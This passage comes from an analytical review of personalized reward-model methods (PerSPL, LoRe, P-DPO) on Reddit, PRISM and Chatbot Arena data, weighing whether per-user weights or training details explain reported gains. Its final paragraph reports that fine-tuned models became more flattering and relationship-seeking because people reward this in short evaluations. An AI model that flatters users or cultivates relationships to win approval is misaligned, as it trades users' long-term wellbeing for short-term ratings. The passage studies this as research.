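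### Individual weights or a better shared model

PerSPL beats the population model, but the individual weights may not be the reason. The method also uses a different loss and different training data, and *PerSPL* does not report results with the same weights for everyone.

On Reddit with 100 comparisons, a version of PerSPL trained only on the real comparisons, without the centring penalty, scored 69.7% on unseen users. The parts specific to PerSPL therefore added 0.4 points, and the other 5.4 points of its lead must have another source. With 150 comparisons, these parts added 0.7 points. They helped seen users more, adding 1.2 and 1.9 points respectively.

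This stripped-down version uses the same features and essentially the same reward function as LoRe, yet it beat LoRe by 1.3 points. Training details can evidently change results by as much as the gains that papers in this field attribute to new methods.

The population model in this comparison also looks weak. With 100 comparisons per seen labeller, it was on average slightly worse than the pretrained reward model that supplied its features. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs, compared with 1.1 for the stripped-down version of PerSPL. A stronger regularization penalty or earlier stopping might have narrowed the gap.

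Three groups have compared LoRe with a population model on Reddit data. They used the same numbers of labellers and comparisons but different features. The table shows accuracy for unseen users.

| Test | Population model | LoRe | LoRe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, 100 comparisons | 60.0 | 66.2 | 6.2 |
| *PerSPL*, 100 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 4.1 |
| Cai and colleagues, 100 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 0.8 |
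| Bose and colleagues, 150 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 2.4 |
| *PerSPL*, 150 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 2.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, 150 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 0.6 |

With 100 comparisons, LoRe's accuracy varies by 2.4 points between the groups, while the population model's varies by 7.8. LoRe's lead is smallest where the population model is best, so most of the larger leads probably reflect poorly fitted population models. In the test by Cai and colleagues, who developed Meta Reward Modeling, there is still a lead of less than a point, which may well be real. Reddit labellers supply more comparisons than most PRISM participants, so their individual tastes should be easier to estimate.

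Another result suggests that LoRe's individual weights do not mainly capture personal taste, as they are meant to. In the *PerSPL* test with 100 comparisons, LoRe was 3.1 points more accurate for unseen labellers than for seen ones, even though the unseen labellers had supplied half as many comparisons. If the weights mainly reflected taste, more data from a person should help. One explanation is that the basis functions memorise the seen labellers' training choices, as they did on Community Alignment. An unseen labeller's weights come from only 50 comparisons and a frozen basis, so they may produce a mixture closer to the population's average, which predicts new choices better.

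Two further experiments could settle where PerSPL's gain comes from. One would give every user the average weights after training, as Eldagla and colleagues did. The other would let a population model learn from the same unjudged responses. Methods for this exist, but *PerSPL* leaves them out of the comparison because they can't represent differences between users. They would be a useful control for that reason. The source of the gain is least certain on Chatbot Arena, where LoRe led the population model by only 0.3 points and there is no test of PerSPL with its parts removed.

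The results of *PerSPL* and of Eldagla and colleagues do not directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different people and tasks. Individual weights could help a little with Reddit summaries and not at all with the conversations in Community Alignment. It would be surprising, though, if the Reddit labellers had the more predictable personal tastes, because the researchers had trained them to a common standard.

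### Asking the participants again

Recorded choices only cover the responses that people happened to see. In PRISM-X, participants judged new responses. The experiment also included a model trained on everyone's pooled choices, a control that PReF's volunteer study lacked. Participants preferred both the pooled model and P-DPO to the original Llama and to a version of it with a description of the user in its prompt. But P-DPO's lead over the pooled model was narrow, and Kirk and colleagues call the gain from individual training marginal.

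A pooled model can adapt to people to some extent without knowing who they are. People with different tastes tend to write different prompts, so the model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question usually like. A population reward model also reads the prompt and can do the same. This helps users, but it reduces how much a separate set of weights for each person can add.

The design put individual training at some disadvantage. The participants' personal embeddings came from choices made two years earlier, and their tastes or expectations may have changed since. One of the four conversation topics, emotional wellbeing, was not part of the original study, so the embeddings had to carry over to a new topic. But all the participants were seen users, which is the easier case for P-DPO.

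Both kinds of fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found that people reward these traits in short evaluations, although the long-term effects may be harmful. Because these tastes are widespread, a model can learn them from pooled choices without any information about the individual.
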